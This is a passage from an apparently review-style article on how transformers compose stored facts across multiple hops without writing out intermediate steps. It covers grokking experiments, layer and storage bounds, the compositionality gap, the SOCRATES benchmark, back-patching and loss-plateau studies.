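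Activation patching at successive checkpoints suggests why training on shorter chains first helps. In the model trained only on four-hop questions, with 100 times the base budget, the lookups for all three bridge entities began to affect the answer around step 17,000. The model that started with shorter chains learned the first lookup in the first stage and one more in each later stage.

In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) prove a similar contrast for a task with N items and k steps. Each step applies a fixed rearrangement of the items, which the model has to learn, and then another given in the prompt. If all the training examples have k steps, any method that learns only from approximate averages over the data, a common way to model gradient descent, needs either a number of examples or an amount of computation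 that grows exponentially with k. If the training data also includes examples with 1, 2, 4 and so on up to k steps, gradient descent needs only about k⁴N⁶ examples, whether it sees the easy ones first or all of them together. The proof uses a simplified transformer with some of its parameters fixed in advance. In an experiment, a standard transformer learned the four-step task from 100,000 examples of mixed length but failed when trained only on four-step examples. The exponential lower bound does not directly cover Yao and colleagues' models, which always had the atomic facts as one-step examples. Mixing lengths also helped those models much less than the theory might suggest, although it roughly halved the data they needed on the small dataset.

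### How many layers does a chain need?

Yao and colleagues examined the successful four-hop model with probes and activation patching. Their questions name the relations before the person, as in "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", so the states at the relations cannot contain bridge entities. Linear probes could recover all the bridge entities only at the last position, just before the answer.

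In the patching test, the researchers paired each question with another that differed only in the entity at one hop. They then copied the last position's state from the second question into the first, one layer at a time, and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. Changing the first bridge entity had the largest effect in layer 1, changing the second mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and later entities mattered in later layers. The model therefore looks up the hops in sequence, as the two-hop circuits do, but in more stages.

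If each hop needs its own layers, shallow models should fail on long chains. The researchers tested this on the small dataset, using budgets that had been enough for 12 layers:

| Hops | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

The models needed three, four and five layers respectively to exceed 90%. This is consistent with each hop requiring one extra layer, but Yao and colleagues call these experiments preliminary, and the shallower models also had fewer parameters.

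They also prove a lower bound on the number of layers L:

L ≥ k / (8pdH),

where p is the number of bits of precision, d is the size of the hidden state and H is the number of attention heads per layer. The proof counts how much information about the relations can reach the tokens from the person's name onwards. There are at most four of these, so attention can bring them at most 4LpdH bits. But for some sets of relations, chains of length k can produce at least (3/2)ᵏ different mappings from starting person to answer. Telling these apart takes more than k/2 bits, which gives the bound.

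The theorem assumes that the attention pattern does not depend on the person in the question. It also applies only to the worst sets of relations, and only if there are at least k + 2 people. Even then, it is very weak for real models. With 12 heads, a hidden state of 768 numbers and 16-bit precision, it requires more than one layer only when a question has over a million hops. The theorem shows that a model of fixed width cannot handle ever longer chains without more layers, but it does not explain why four hops need four or five layers in the experiments.

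A different task can need far fewer layers. Wang, Nichani and colleagues construct a transformer that solves their k-step task with log₂k + 1 layers, or five layers for 16 steps. Their prompt has a position for every item at every step, so the model can combine neighboring steps in parallel and double the length of the combined chains in each layer. Yao and colleagues' theorem does not cover this construction, because what each position attends to depends on the items. Yao and colleagues' questions also give only one person and a list of relations, and the models they trained did not find a parallel solution.

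### Storage

Ravfogel and colleagues show that a transformer with k layers can answer every k-hop question if each feed-forward layer is wide enough to store all the atomic facts. The circuit's total storage then grows in proportion to k, not exponentially. Storing every chain's answer in the subject's embedding would take far more space, since 17 relations can form 83,521 four-hop chains. With a chain of thought, one layer is enough for any number of hops.

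Johnston and colleagues found evidence that models store each fact twice, but that evidence covers only two-hop questions. When their models wrote out the middle step, one copy appeared to be enough. Suppose an ordinary transformer that answers immediately needed one copy of each fact for each position in the chain. If so, four-hop questions about 1,000 people with 17 relations would take about 680,000 bits, while memorizing every answer would take more than 800 million. At 2 bits per parameter, that is about 340,000 parameters compared with over 400 million.

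Johnston and colleagues' very small models had enough capacity to compose, but they got stuck memorizing when the data had 4 relations instead of 17. With 4 relations, each person had four times as many two-hop questions as single-fact questions about relations, but two-hop questions appeared ten times as often in training. Learning one two-hop answer therefore reduced the total loss 2.5 times as much as learning one atomic fact. With 17 relations, the ratio would have been about 0.6. The researchers think the models filled their limited capacity with two-hop answers and had no room left for the atomic facts. To start composing, the models would first have had to forget some of those answers, which would have raised the loss.

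Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, report a much lower capacity for a different task. They trained models on incomplete collections of facts and asked them to fill in missing ones that followed from hidden rules, such as that a father's father is a grandfather. The smallest model that achieved the best results handled about 0.008 bits per parameter of "graph search entropy", a measure of the uncertainty in following links through the collection. That is 250 times less than the 2 bits per parameter for stored facts, but the two figures measure different things, because Johnston and colleagues counted the information in the facts a model had learned, whereas graph search entropy describes how hard it is to search among them. The models in the 2025 study also had to discover the rules.

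## Latent composition in pretrained models

Pretrained models learn from ordinary text rather than a curated set of facts and two-hop questions. Some facts appear thousands of times and others once, and nobody chooses which combinations the text states explicitly. Researchers have tried to find out whether such models still learn to combine facts within one forward pass and, if so, when in training they start.

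### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues (2023) asked the GPT-3 models two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. The models often failed even when they could answer both underlying questions, a failure the researchers called the compositionality gap. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the gap as the proportion of examples where a model gets both single steps right but the combined question wrong. If a model gets both steps right for all of 100 examples but answers only 60 of the combined questions correctly, the gap is 40%.

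Larger GPT-3 models answered more single-fact questions correctly, but their two-hop accuracy improved more slowly, so the gap did not shrink with size. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* also found a gap in newer models, including Llama 3 and OLMo 2, on a wider range of tasks. These include naming the capital of the country where a park is located and giving the Spanish for a word's opposite.

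The measure counts every correct answer as composition. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) searched Dolma, a public training corpus of over 4 billion documents, for the subjects and answers of Press and colleagues' questions. At least one document contained both the subject and the answer for 85% of the questions, and for all of those about the capital of a celebrity's country. This does not prove that a model learned the answers from those documents, but if some correct answers came from such shortcuts, the real gap was wider than measured.

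### Testing each hop separately

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked at hidden states instead of scoring answers. They gave LLaMA-2 models 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

One test of the first hop used the logit lens to measure how strongly the model's internal state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" pointed to the first token of "Stevie Wonder". The test compared this reading with readings from prompts that changed the song to "Thriller" or replaced "singer" with another relation. If the model does the first hop, the reading should be higher for the original prompt.

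To test the second hop, they nudged the same state in the direction that raised the reading. If the model uses the bridge entity, this should make its predictions more like those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is".

A model that did neither hop would pass each test about half the time. The table shows how often the models passed at their best layer:

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, changed song or other subject | 71% | 72% | 78% |
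| First hop, changed relation | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% |

The evidence is stronger for the first hop than for the second, and only the first-hop evidence grows with model size. The smallest model passed both tests on at most 46% of prompts, compared with 25% by chance. Results varied widely by type of question. On questions about the founder of the university where someone studied, all three models passed the second-hop test more than 80% of the time.

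However, the second-hop test may miss some composition. It pushes the state towards the form that makes the model output "Stevie", but *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* later found that putting a bridge entity into this form did not help the second hop. A model's second hop could therefore work without responding to the push. The test also checks only whether the predictions move in the right direction, however slightly, not whether the answer is correct.

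### Does the first hop finish too late?

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied six LLaMA and Pythia models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. They read hidden states with Patchscopes, a method that gets the model to describe its own states in words. The researchers save a state from the two-hop question and insert it into a second prompt, which contains descriptions such as "Samsung: Samsung is a South Korean multinational corporation" and ends with a placeholder. If the model then writes about John Lennon, the state encodes John Lennon. Patchscopes can work in early layers where the logit lens reveals nothing.

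*Hopping Too Late* found that, for questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the bridge entity could be read at the end of "the performer of Imagine" in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it had answered correctly. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge entity first appeared around layer 8 on average, and the final answer appeared at the last position around layer 17. Information passed between the two positions mostly in the middle layers. This matches the order in the small transformers' circuit, although *Layer-Order Inversion* later reported many exceptions.

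Biran and colleagues suspected that models sometimes fail because they identify John Lennon too late, after the layers that store the second fact. To test this, they collected questions that a model answered incorrectly even though it knew both facts, and tried to repair them with a method called back-patching:

1. Run the model on the question and save the hidden state at "Imagine" after a later layer, such as layer 20.
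2. Run the same question again, but replace the state at "Imagine" after an earlier layer, such as layer 8, with the saved one.
3. Let the model continue from there. The saved state now goes through layers 9 to 20 a second time, so the model can use the facts in those layers again.
4. Repeat this for the other pairs of later and earlier layers, and count the question as repaired if any pair gives the right answer.

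Back-patching at the end of the first-hop description repaired 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model, and back-patching at the last position repaired 36% to 62%. Back-patching works like one extra loop through part of the network, without retraining, so these results fit the finding that small looped transformers can use facts that ordinary ones cannot.

These percentages count the best result from many attempts, though. A 32-layer model has nearly 500 pairs of layers, and some of them might produce the right answer by luck. A useful control would be to measure how often back-patching produces a particular wrong answer, such as another musician's spouse.

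The evidence that failures come from late first hops is also mixed. In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared 0.2 to 3 layers later on average in failed questions than in successful ones, but in the other two it appeared slightly earlier. When the researchers back-patched the first-hop description in LLaMA 2 13B, states from the lower layers worked best. Some of these repairs may therefore have worked by letting the model attempt the first hop again, rather than by giving it more layers for the second.

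### Real facts without shortcuts

To measure composition more strictly, Yang and colleagues built SOCRATES, a set of 7,232 two-hop questions about real facts. For example, one type asks for the national anthem of the country where a university is, and another for the Nobel laureate in the year of someone's birth. The researchers took several steps to exclude shortcuts:

- They removed questions where the subject's name gives away the bridge entity, as it does for the country of the University of Washington.
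- They removed every question whose subject and answer appeared together, under any of their known names, in any of about 4.8 billion documents.
- For each model, they left out questions that it could also answer without the subject, because it might have guessed the answer.
- They also left out answers in which the model wrote the bridge entity first.

The 4.8 billion documents come from public training corpora and stand in for the private training data of models such as GPT-4o. As a further check, the researchers took the questions with a country as the bridge and removed any whose subject and answer appeared together in Google's search results. This caused a relative drop in scores of only about 3%, averaged over the five models with enough remaining questions.

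They then measured latent composability, the share of two-hop questions that a model answers correctly when it knows both facts. Here are the results for the two best of the 41 models:

| Model | All questions | Country as bridge | Year as bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.4% | 82.6% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | 84.5% | 5.7% |

With a chain of thought, GPT-4o scored 92.8% across all questions. On a similar set without the precautions against shortcuts, average latent composability was about three times as high as on SOCRATES.

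The overall scores are low because 6,975 of the 7,232 questions have a year as the bridge. Only 166 have a country, and 123 of those ask for a national anthem. The scores of over 80% are good evidence that models can compose some real facts, but they do not show that models can do this for facts about countries in general.

Yang and colleagues suggest that countries are so much easier because training text may combine facts about them more often, though they have not tested this. This explanation would fit the results from small transformers, which can use a fact as the second hop only if they were trained on examples that use it that way. Text might often describe a country indirectly and then mention its anthem, but rarely describe a year as someone's birth year and then name that year's chemistry prize winner. The first hop may differ too, since Patchscopes found the bridge entity in Mistral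 7B more often when it was a country than when it was a year.

### Composition and a shortcut in the same answer

A model can also use both routes at once. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) uses attribution graphs to examine how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. These graphs break a model's activity into features (patterns that often correspond to a recognizable concept) and trace how the features affect one another.

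The features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped activate features that promote the answer "Austin". But the Dallas features also linked directly to "Austin". The researchers suppressed some of the features to check that the graph described what the model was doing.

Dallas and Austin often appear together in text, so a shortcut is not surprising. This one prompt shows that evidence of a shortcut doesn't rule out composition, but it cannot show how often models use both routes. A strict test such as SOCRATES removes questions with likely shortcuts, so it may also remove some that the model could have answered by composing facts.

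### Newer models do much better

Redwood Research's tests from 2026 include more recent models. The questions use numbers to connect largely unrelated facts, and the model must answer immediately. For example, to name the winner of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium, a model has to recall that the atomic number is 43 and then recall the winner for 1943.

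The researchers also tried adding filler after the question, in the form of the numbers from 1 to 300:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

Progress was not uniform, since Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Claude Opus 4. With four hops, every model was at or near chance.

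Repeating the question several times helped about as much as filler. Both give the model more positions where it can look up facts and pass the results to higher layers. The extra text is fixed in advance, so the model can't use it to write down the bridge entity. It also adds no layers, so the longest possible sequence of lookups stays the same. Repetition may also help because every word in the second copy can draw on the whole question from the first layer onwards.

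The tests guard against memorization and guessing mainly through the choice of questions. The questions use unusual combinations of facts. For example, few texts would mention technetium together with the 1943 chemistry prize. Each question template has many possible answers, so always giving the most common one would score below 5%. The questions also avoid phrases such as "the 17th US president", which a model could treat almost as another name for Andrew Johnson. Unlike SOCRATES, these tests rely on the combinations being unusual rather than on a search of the training data, and they use fairly few templates.

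Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-step questions correctly, so missing knowledge is not the main problem for this model. It also answered two-hop and three-hop questions perfectly when the prompt contained a table of facts for each step and repeated both the question and the tables. It could therefore follow a chain of lookups in one pass, but had trouble when it had to retrieve the facts from memory.

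The figures for Gemini 3 Pro are less certain because users cannot turn off its reasoning. The researchers began the answer for the model and marked it wrong if the response contained any reasoning. They thought it unlikely that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the scores, partly because the model still failed on four-hop questions.

The low scores on SOCRATES questions about years probably don't reflect a fixed limit on models' ability to use numbers as bridge entities. In the newer results, GPT-4 scores 9.7%, close to the best models' scores on those questions, and Gemini 3 Pro scores about six times as high. The comparison is rough because the questions differ, and it doesn't show what caused the improvement. Newer models may be better at composition in general, or they may have been trained on more text that combines the relevant facts.

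### Do models need to see facts combined in pretraining?

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) controls a model's training data by using biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person has six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, plus one friend and one enemy. The researchers split the people into two groups of 50,000, with no friendships or enmities across the two groups.

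They trained GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of everyone, each in five versions with different wording and order. For the exposed half, they also added text that combined two facts. It came in several forms:

- A sentence without the bridge entity, such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford."
- A sentence that names the bridge entity, such as "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford."
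- The same information as structured triples, with or without the bridge entity.

After pretraining, they fine-tuned the models on questions about 75% of the exposed people. They then tested them on the other exposed people and on the unexposed half. The table shows the main results for GPT-2 Small:

| Combined text in pretraining | Exposed, one hop | Exposed, two hops | Unexposed, one hop | Unexposed, two hops |
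|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 1% | 97% | 1% |
| Sentences without the bridge | 83% | 54% | 75% | 1% |
| Sentences with the bridge | 96% | 2% | 89% | 2% |
| Triples without the bridge | 96% | 71% | 40% | 1% |
| Triples with the bridge | 97% | 2% | 37% | 2% |
| All four of these forms | 99% | 76% | 82% | 1% |

Text that names the bridge entity did not help on its own, probably because the model can predict it without doing the first hop. To complete "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in", the model only has to look up Delia Crane's birthplace. Without her name, it has to either work out who the friend is or memorize "Ashford" as a fact about Marcus.

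None of the formats helped with the unexposed people. In some conditions, the models had forgotten many single facts about them, but forgetting cannot fully explain the failure, because a Llama-style model of the same size, trained on triples without the bridge entity, correctly answered 99% of single-fact questions about unexposed people but only 1% of two-hop questions. Three-hop accuracy stayed at 1% or 2% for everyone, including people whose two-hop facts the model had been trained on.

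Increasing model size did not help either. Without combined text in pretraining, GPT-2 models with 124 million to 774 million parameters all scored 1% on two-hop questions about the unexposed people, even after fine-tuning on two-hop questions about others. Karmim and colleagues conclude that latent composition requires exposure to combined facts during pretraining.

### Composition or memorized combinations?

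The results for exposed people may not show composition. The researchers kept the test questions out of the fine-tuning data, but they don't describe keeping the same combined facts out of the pretraining data. If the pretraining data included the statement that Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford, the model could have memorized it and needed fine-tuning only to learn how to answer questions about it.

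Two other results make memorization look likely. After training on all four forms, the model answered 76% of two-hop questions about exposed test people correctly, but only 60% of those for which it also got both single-fact questions right. A model that composed the facts should do better when it can recall both. It also named a person's friend or enemy correctly only 60% of the time, less often than it answered two-hop questions correctly. This isn't conclusive, because Ye and colleagues found that a model can use a bridge entity that it cannot name. But Karmim and colleagues also suspect that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a reusable way of combining facts.

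The experiment therefore gives clearer evidence of what models fail to do without exposure than of what they learn from it. It also cannot show which part of a question needs exposure, because the unexposed people never appear in combined text as the subject, the bridge or the answer. In Balesni and colleagues' Scala experiment, Llama sometimes succeeded although no text had used the invented people in a combined fact, so exposure to the bridge entity may be enough. Baton's results on the second graph show that at least one architecture does not need exposure.

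Natural text may provide exposure in other ways. A long document might name Delia as Marcus's friend in one paragraph and give her birthplace in another, without stating the combined fact. The researchers leave open whether enough text like this could replace direct examples.

### When the ability appears

Pan and colleagues write in their survey that language models often acquire multi-step reasoning suddenly rather than gradually, but their most detailed example is Wang and colleagues' small transformer. To see whether the same happens in pretraining, researchers need checkpoints from a language model's pretraining and, ideally, a record of the training data used up to each one.

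OLMo 7B's developers published 557 checkpoints, one for every 1,000 training steps, along with the training text in the order it was used. Yang and colleagues could therefore select two-hop questions whose subject and answer never appeared together in a training sequence, and track the model's answers across checkpoints.

For 110 of these questions, OLMo at some point in training knew both facts and showed no sign of guessing the answer. It answered only 13 of the 110 correctly at any checkpoint. For 12 of those 13, it began to answer correctly only after it had learned both facts. In the example the researchers show in full, the model first read each pair of connected entities together many times, then learned the single facts, and later answered the two-hop question.

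This is good evidence that ordinary pretraining can produce some latent composition, because the researchers could check the model's training text. It is much weaker evidence about timing. With 557 checkpoints, a model has many chances to give a correct answer once by accident, and 13 questions are too few to show whether the ability arrived suddenly or gradually. Any model must also learn facts before it can compose them, so the order does not show that composition came long after the model was able to learn it.

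The small transformers trained repeatedly on the same examples, so their late improvement cannot have come from new data. A language model in pretraining keeps training on new text. If it starts to combine two facts only late in training, the circuit may have needed a long time to form, or the model may only recently have trained on enough text that uses the second fact in a combination. Both can also happen together, with each new example strengthening a circuit that is already forming.

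Neither the OLMo analysis nor the experiments by Karmim and colleagues distinguish late formation of composition from gradual accumulation of exposure. The OLMo analysis excludes text that contains both the subject and the answer, but does not count how often the model was trained on the second hop from other subjects. Karmim and colleagues control exposure, but they compare finished models rather than following composition through training.

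To separate the effect of longer training from that of exposure to new text, researchers could start from an OLMo checkpoint that knows a set of facts but cannot combine them, and continue training it on a fixed collection of text. If the model learned to combine the facts after many passes, new text could not be the reason. A second run, with the same number of training steps, could add new text that uses the same facts as second hops. If only the model from the second run improved, the cause would be the new text rather than the additional training.

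## Does late composition show that the parts must form together?

The circuit that chains two facts has several parts, and small transformers often acquire it long after they have fitted their training data. One possible explanation for the delay is that each part is useless until the others exist. The full argument has four premises:

1. To answer two-hop questions, a circuit needs a first lookup, a second lookup, and a way to bring the bridge entity and the second relation together for the second lookup.
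2. No part improves the model's two-hop answers by itself.
3. Training strengthens a part only if this lowers the loss, so it gives the parts little push until they happen to coincide.
4. The delay that researchers observe is the wait for this coincidence.

Patching experiments on finished models support the first premise well. Whether the others hold depends heavily on the training data.

### The first lookup has its own reward

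A model can learn the first lookup, such as finding that Russ's spouse is Hay, before that lookup helps with any two-hop question. The lookup alone does not tell the model where Hay was born, but most training sets also contain the atomic fact "Russ's spouse is Hay", and the model needs the same lookup to predict it. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that they could read most bridge entities from the middle layers of a model that could answer almost no unseen questions. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* adds that the layer where the bridge entity appears changes only early in the memorization phase.

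The second relation is also useful before the circuit is complete. In the graph that Wang and colleagues used, a model that uses only "birthplace" can narrow 2,000 possible answers to at most about 200. Its guess will rarely be right, but its loss will fall.

The second lookup can't lower the loss on its own, because the upper layers can use a copy of Hay's birthplace only if the first lookup has delivered Hay. Premise 2 is right about this part. But once the first lookup works, even a weak second lookup can lower the loss, so the two no longer have to appear at once.

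The two lookups still depend on each other to some extent, because the first may produce a bridge entity that is readable but that the second can't use. But one part can be ready long before the other. The looped transformer that He and colleagues trained could find the bridge entity for set-aside facts roughly 700,000 steps before it could use that entity reliably. This gap suggests that the parts don't have to form together.

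### Taking the reward away

The argument is more convincing when nothing in the training data rewards the first lookup on its own. Ye and colleagues created this case by removing all the atomic facts, and their model then took much longer to learn to answer unseen in-distribution questions.

Competition with memorization does not easily explain why the atomic facts matter so much. At a φ of 7.2, the memorizing circuit needs at least 4.1 times as much storage as the generalizing circuit when the atomic facts are included, and at least 3.6 times as much when they are removed. By this measure, the pressure to generalize is nearly as strong without them.

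However, the atomic facts also directly specify which descriptions refer to the same person. The speed-up could come from this information even if the parts could form separately.

Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, tested how training on every step of a chain affects learning when the chain is given in the input. Each input contained four interleaved chains of random symbols, so the model had no facts to memorize. When the training target was only the last symbol of a three-step chain, none of 64 transformers with one to eight layers learned the task in 10,000 training steps. When the target included every symbol along the chain, models did learn, and they always learned the earlier symbols first.

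He then followed a 24-layer model as it learned four-step chains with these intermediate targets. The first lookup appeared abruptly, more than halfway through training. It used two attention heads (separate units in the attention layers). One linked the two symbols in each pair, and the other followed that link. A third head soon reused them for the second step, and two more heads completed the chain. The last head took noticeably longer to form than the one before it.

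The heads therefore did not all have to form together once each step had its own target. But the first lookup needed two heads, so having to form both together may explain the initial wait. The failures without intermediate targets are consistent with premise 3, though longer training might have changed the result.

Yao and colleagues found a similar contrast with stored facts. The bridge entities in four-hop questions began to affect the answer at the same time, unless the model had started with shorter chains. Patching would probably give this result even if the parts had not formed together, because changing the first bridge entity can affect the answer only if the later lookups work. If the first lookup had formed much earlier, patching would still have shown no effect until the rest of the chain worked.

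Wang, Nichani and colleagues prove that learning only from full-length examples gets exponentially harder as chains get longer, which gives premise 3 a rigorous basis for long chains. But this growth rate doesn't determine how long a model takes to start composing two facts, the case where researchers have measured the delay most carefully.

### Why the delay almost disappears at high φ

The effect of φ is harder to reconcile with the fourth premise. In Wang, Yue and colleagues' experiments, the model needed about 700,000 steps to generalize to in-distribution questions at φ = 7.2 but fewer than 25,000 at φ = 18, although it had to build the same parts in both cases.

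Perhaps the model simply gets more practice at a higher φ. Per training step, though, it gets almost the same amount. If every training example is equally likely to appear in a batch of 512, the numbers are:

| φ | Atomic facts | Two-hop examples | Two-hop examples per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 | 40,000 | 273,600 | 447 |
| 18 | 40,000 | 684,000 | 484 |

The number of two-hop examples per batch and the number of times each fact serves as a second hop both rise by only 8%. The frequency of each question changes much more. At φ = 18, the model has far more answers to memorize and sees each one less often. Competition with memorization is therefore a better explanation for the long delay than a lack of opportunities for the parts to coincide.

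More varied questions could also help the parts form at the same time, because updates from different questions may reinforce only the changes that work for all of them. But memorization is still important in this explanation, since repeated questions let the model fit each answer separately.

Memorization can also directly weaken the training signal for composition. If a model gives the right answer a probability of p, its loss is −log p, and the gradient with respect to that answer's score is p − 1. The gradient's size is 0.99 when p = 0.01, but only 0.01 when p = 0.99. Once the model has memorized that Russ's spouse was born in Showing, the loss on this question contributes almost nothing to learning a second lookup. The remaining pressure to learn one comes mostly from weight decay and from gradient descent's bias towards efficient solutions.

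The need for coordination may still explain why the model memorizes first. Varma and colleagues assume that memorizing circuits form faster than generalizing ones but do not explain why. A memorized answer needs only one link from the question to the answer, whereas composition needs several parts that work together. Composition may therefore start slowly, and memorization then removes most of the error that would have trained it. On this view, competition from memorization would explain why the delay can last for hundreds of thousands of steps.

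### Are sharp thresholds evidence of coordination?

If the parts reinforce each other once they are present together, accuracy should rise suddenly. Yao and colleagues did find sharp thresholds when they increased the amount of training data, and Pan and colleagues describe sudden transitions during training.

But a gradual change inside the model can produce those sudden jumps in accuracy. An answer counts as correct only when it outranks every other token, so many answers can suddenly become correct even if their scores grow slowly. Pan and colleagues themselves describe the generalizing circuit as gradually replacing the memorizing one. A threshold in the amount of data is even weaker evidence, since it may mark the point at which the training questions overlap enough to identify the bridge entities.

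The timing also differs between facts. Ye and colleagues found that the model learned to use a fact as a second hop sooner if that fact was practised more often. If the whole delay were a wait for the parts of one circuit to coincide, most facts should become usable as second hops at about the same time.

### Two facts in the prompt

When a transformer stores facts in its weights, the time it needs to build a circuit is hard to separate from the time it needs to replace memorized answers. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* avoids this problem by putting the facts in the prompt.

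The researchers trained a three-layer transformer with one attention head per layer. Each prompt contained five separate two-hop chains, followed by the starting name of one of them. With two chains, it might read:

Russ Hay, Tove Lod, Hay Showing, Lod Merrin, Russ

The right answer is "Showing". The chains could interleave in any order, but each chain's first fact always came before its second. The model's input contained only the names, without commas or relations. The names changed roles between prompts, so Hay might link Russ to Showing in one and be the final answer in another.

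Every training step used 512 new prompts. Memorizing that Russ leads to Showing would not help with the next prompt, so a memorizing circuit could not fit the training data and then delay a generalizing one. The model also did not need a second copy of any fact, because attention made both facts available to every layer.

There was still a delay. Over about the first 400 steps, the model learned to choose one of the five final names at random, which is right 20% of the time. After about step 800, it switched abruptly to the right answer and soon reached 100% accuracy.

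### From guessing to following the chain

The guessing phase already required some computation. The model had to tell final names such as "Showing" from bridge entities such as "Hay", although both appear as the second name in a pair. It did this as follows:

1. In the second layer, the second name in each pair collects information about the first names of all the pairs so far.
2. In the third layer, the last "Russ" in the prompt attends equally to the second names in all the pairs.
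3. Each second name raises its own score and lowers the scores of the first names it has collected.

"Hay" gains score from "Russ Hay" but loses score from "Hay Showing", where it comes first. "Showing" never comes first, so nothing cancels its score. The same is true of the four other final names, and the model cannot choose among the five.

After the switch, the model follows the chain one fact at a time:

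1. In the first layer, the second name in each pair copies the first. The state at "Hay" now also contains "Russ", and the state at "Showing" also contains "Hay".
2. In the second layer, the last "Russ" finds the state that contains a copy of "Russ" and retrieves "Hay".
3. In the third layer, it uses "Hay" to find the state that contains a copy of "Hay", and retrieves "Showing".

Attention does all of this. When the researchers skipped the feed-forward layers, accuracy stayed nearly the same throughout training.

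Guessing also trained one part of the final circuit, which could therefore form before the others. To answer "Showing", the model needs the state at "Showing" to raise that name's score when the last position attends to it. By step 400, final names already raised their own scores by an average of 7.14, compared with 0.01 at the start and 11.50 at step 2,000.

The paper is less clear about when the first layer begins copying. Its main text says the first layer already copies names within pairs during the guessing phase, but its appendix describes that layer at step 400 as attending equally to all previous tokens. If the main text is right, the model is missing only the two lookups when it makes the switch, but the copying may have formed together with them if the appendix is right.

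### A model with three parameters

To find out what causes the abrupt change, the researchers replaced the transformer with a much simpler model that could only follow the chain. It has one parameter for each step: α for copying within pairs, β for finding Hay and γ for finding Showing. They determine how strongly each step works:

w₁ = g(α, N), w₂ = g(βw₁, 2N), w₃ = g(γw₁w₂, 2N),

where g(u, M) = eᵘ / (eᵘ + M) approximates the share of attention that goes to the right token, and N reflects the length of the prompt. The loss depends only on w₃, the strength of the final answer.

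These equations express premise 3 mathematically. The gradient for γ is proportional to w₁w₂, so training barely changes γ while the first two steps are weak. If w₁ and w₂ are both 0.05, the gradient is 1/400 of what it would be if both were 1. When γ is zero, α and β have no gradient because improving them cannot affect the answer.

In the simulation, the loss stayed flat for about 1,000 steps, then fell suddenly as all three parameters rose together. The researchers conclude that the transformer's slow early progress comes from guessing, and the abrupt change comes from learning to follow the chain.

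The simulation also shows that competition is not necessary for a delay followed by a sudden change. In the full transformer, guessing might have delayed the final circuit in the same way as memorization, but the simple model cannot guess and the delay still occurs.

However, the simple model assumes much of what the argument needs to prove. It is rewarded only for the final answer, and it has no other useful computation that could train the copying step first. It can also convert attention on "Showing" into a higher score for "Showing" from the start, which the transformer had to learn to do. The experiment shows that mutual dependence can cause a plateau, but not that it causes most of the delay in a transformer that stores its facts. The lengths of the two plateaus can't be compared either, because the two models used different optimizers and learning rates.

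They also tested Llama 2 7B on chains of invented facts in English. Adding one distracting chain roughly halved the probability of the right answer, as it would if the model were guessing between the two final names. After fine-tuning on 1,000 prompts with one distracting chain each, the model could handle prompts with four. It had evidently learned to follow the chain rather than a trick that worked only with two chains. The researchers suggest that Llama had been just short of the abrupt change, but they compare the model only before and after fine-tuning, so they can't show how suddenly it changed. A pretrained model may also have most of the necessary attention heads already, so it would need less time to connect them.

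### Do all the parts hold each other back equally?

If each part depended on the others to form, supplying any one of them should shorten the plateau. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, tested this with a one-layer transformer that learned to add neighboring numbers, using new data at every step to rule out memorization. The plateau disappeared when they gave a new model the finished attention pattern, but it remained when they supplied the finished feed-forward layer or embeddings instead.

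Learning where to attend was therefore the main obstacle in their task. Attention moved gradually towards the right positions while the loss was nearly flat, so a model can change during a plateau. Adding neighboring numbers is not a two-hop task, but the same intervention could show which of the three steps in the in-context experiment causes the delay.

In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of 12-layer transformer on two tasks and compared them. Both tasks had one to four hops. In the first, each number told the model how many positions to move back. In the second, the model had to match letters between pairs, much as a model matches "Hay" in the chain from Russ to Showing.

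The model learned to answer number questions with one hop first, then two, three and four, but it learned letter questions of all four lengths at almost the same time. Urrutia and colleagues attribute this difference to an attention head in layer 11, which developed last and was needed for letter questions of every length. Several abilities can therefore appear together because one shared part was missing, even if the other parts formed earlier. The evidence for this explanation is mainly the timing of the changes.

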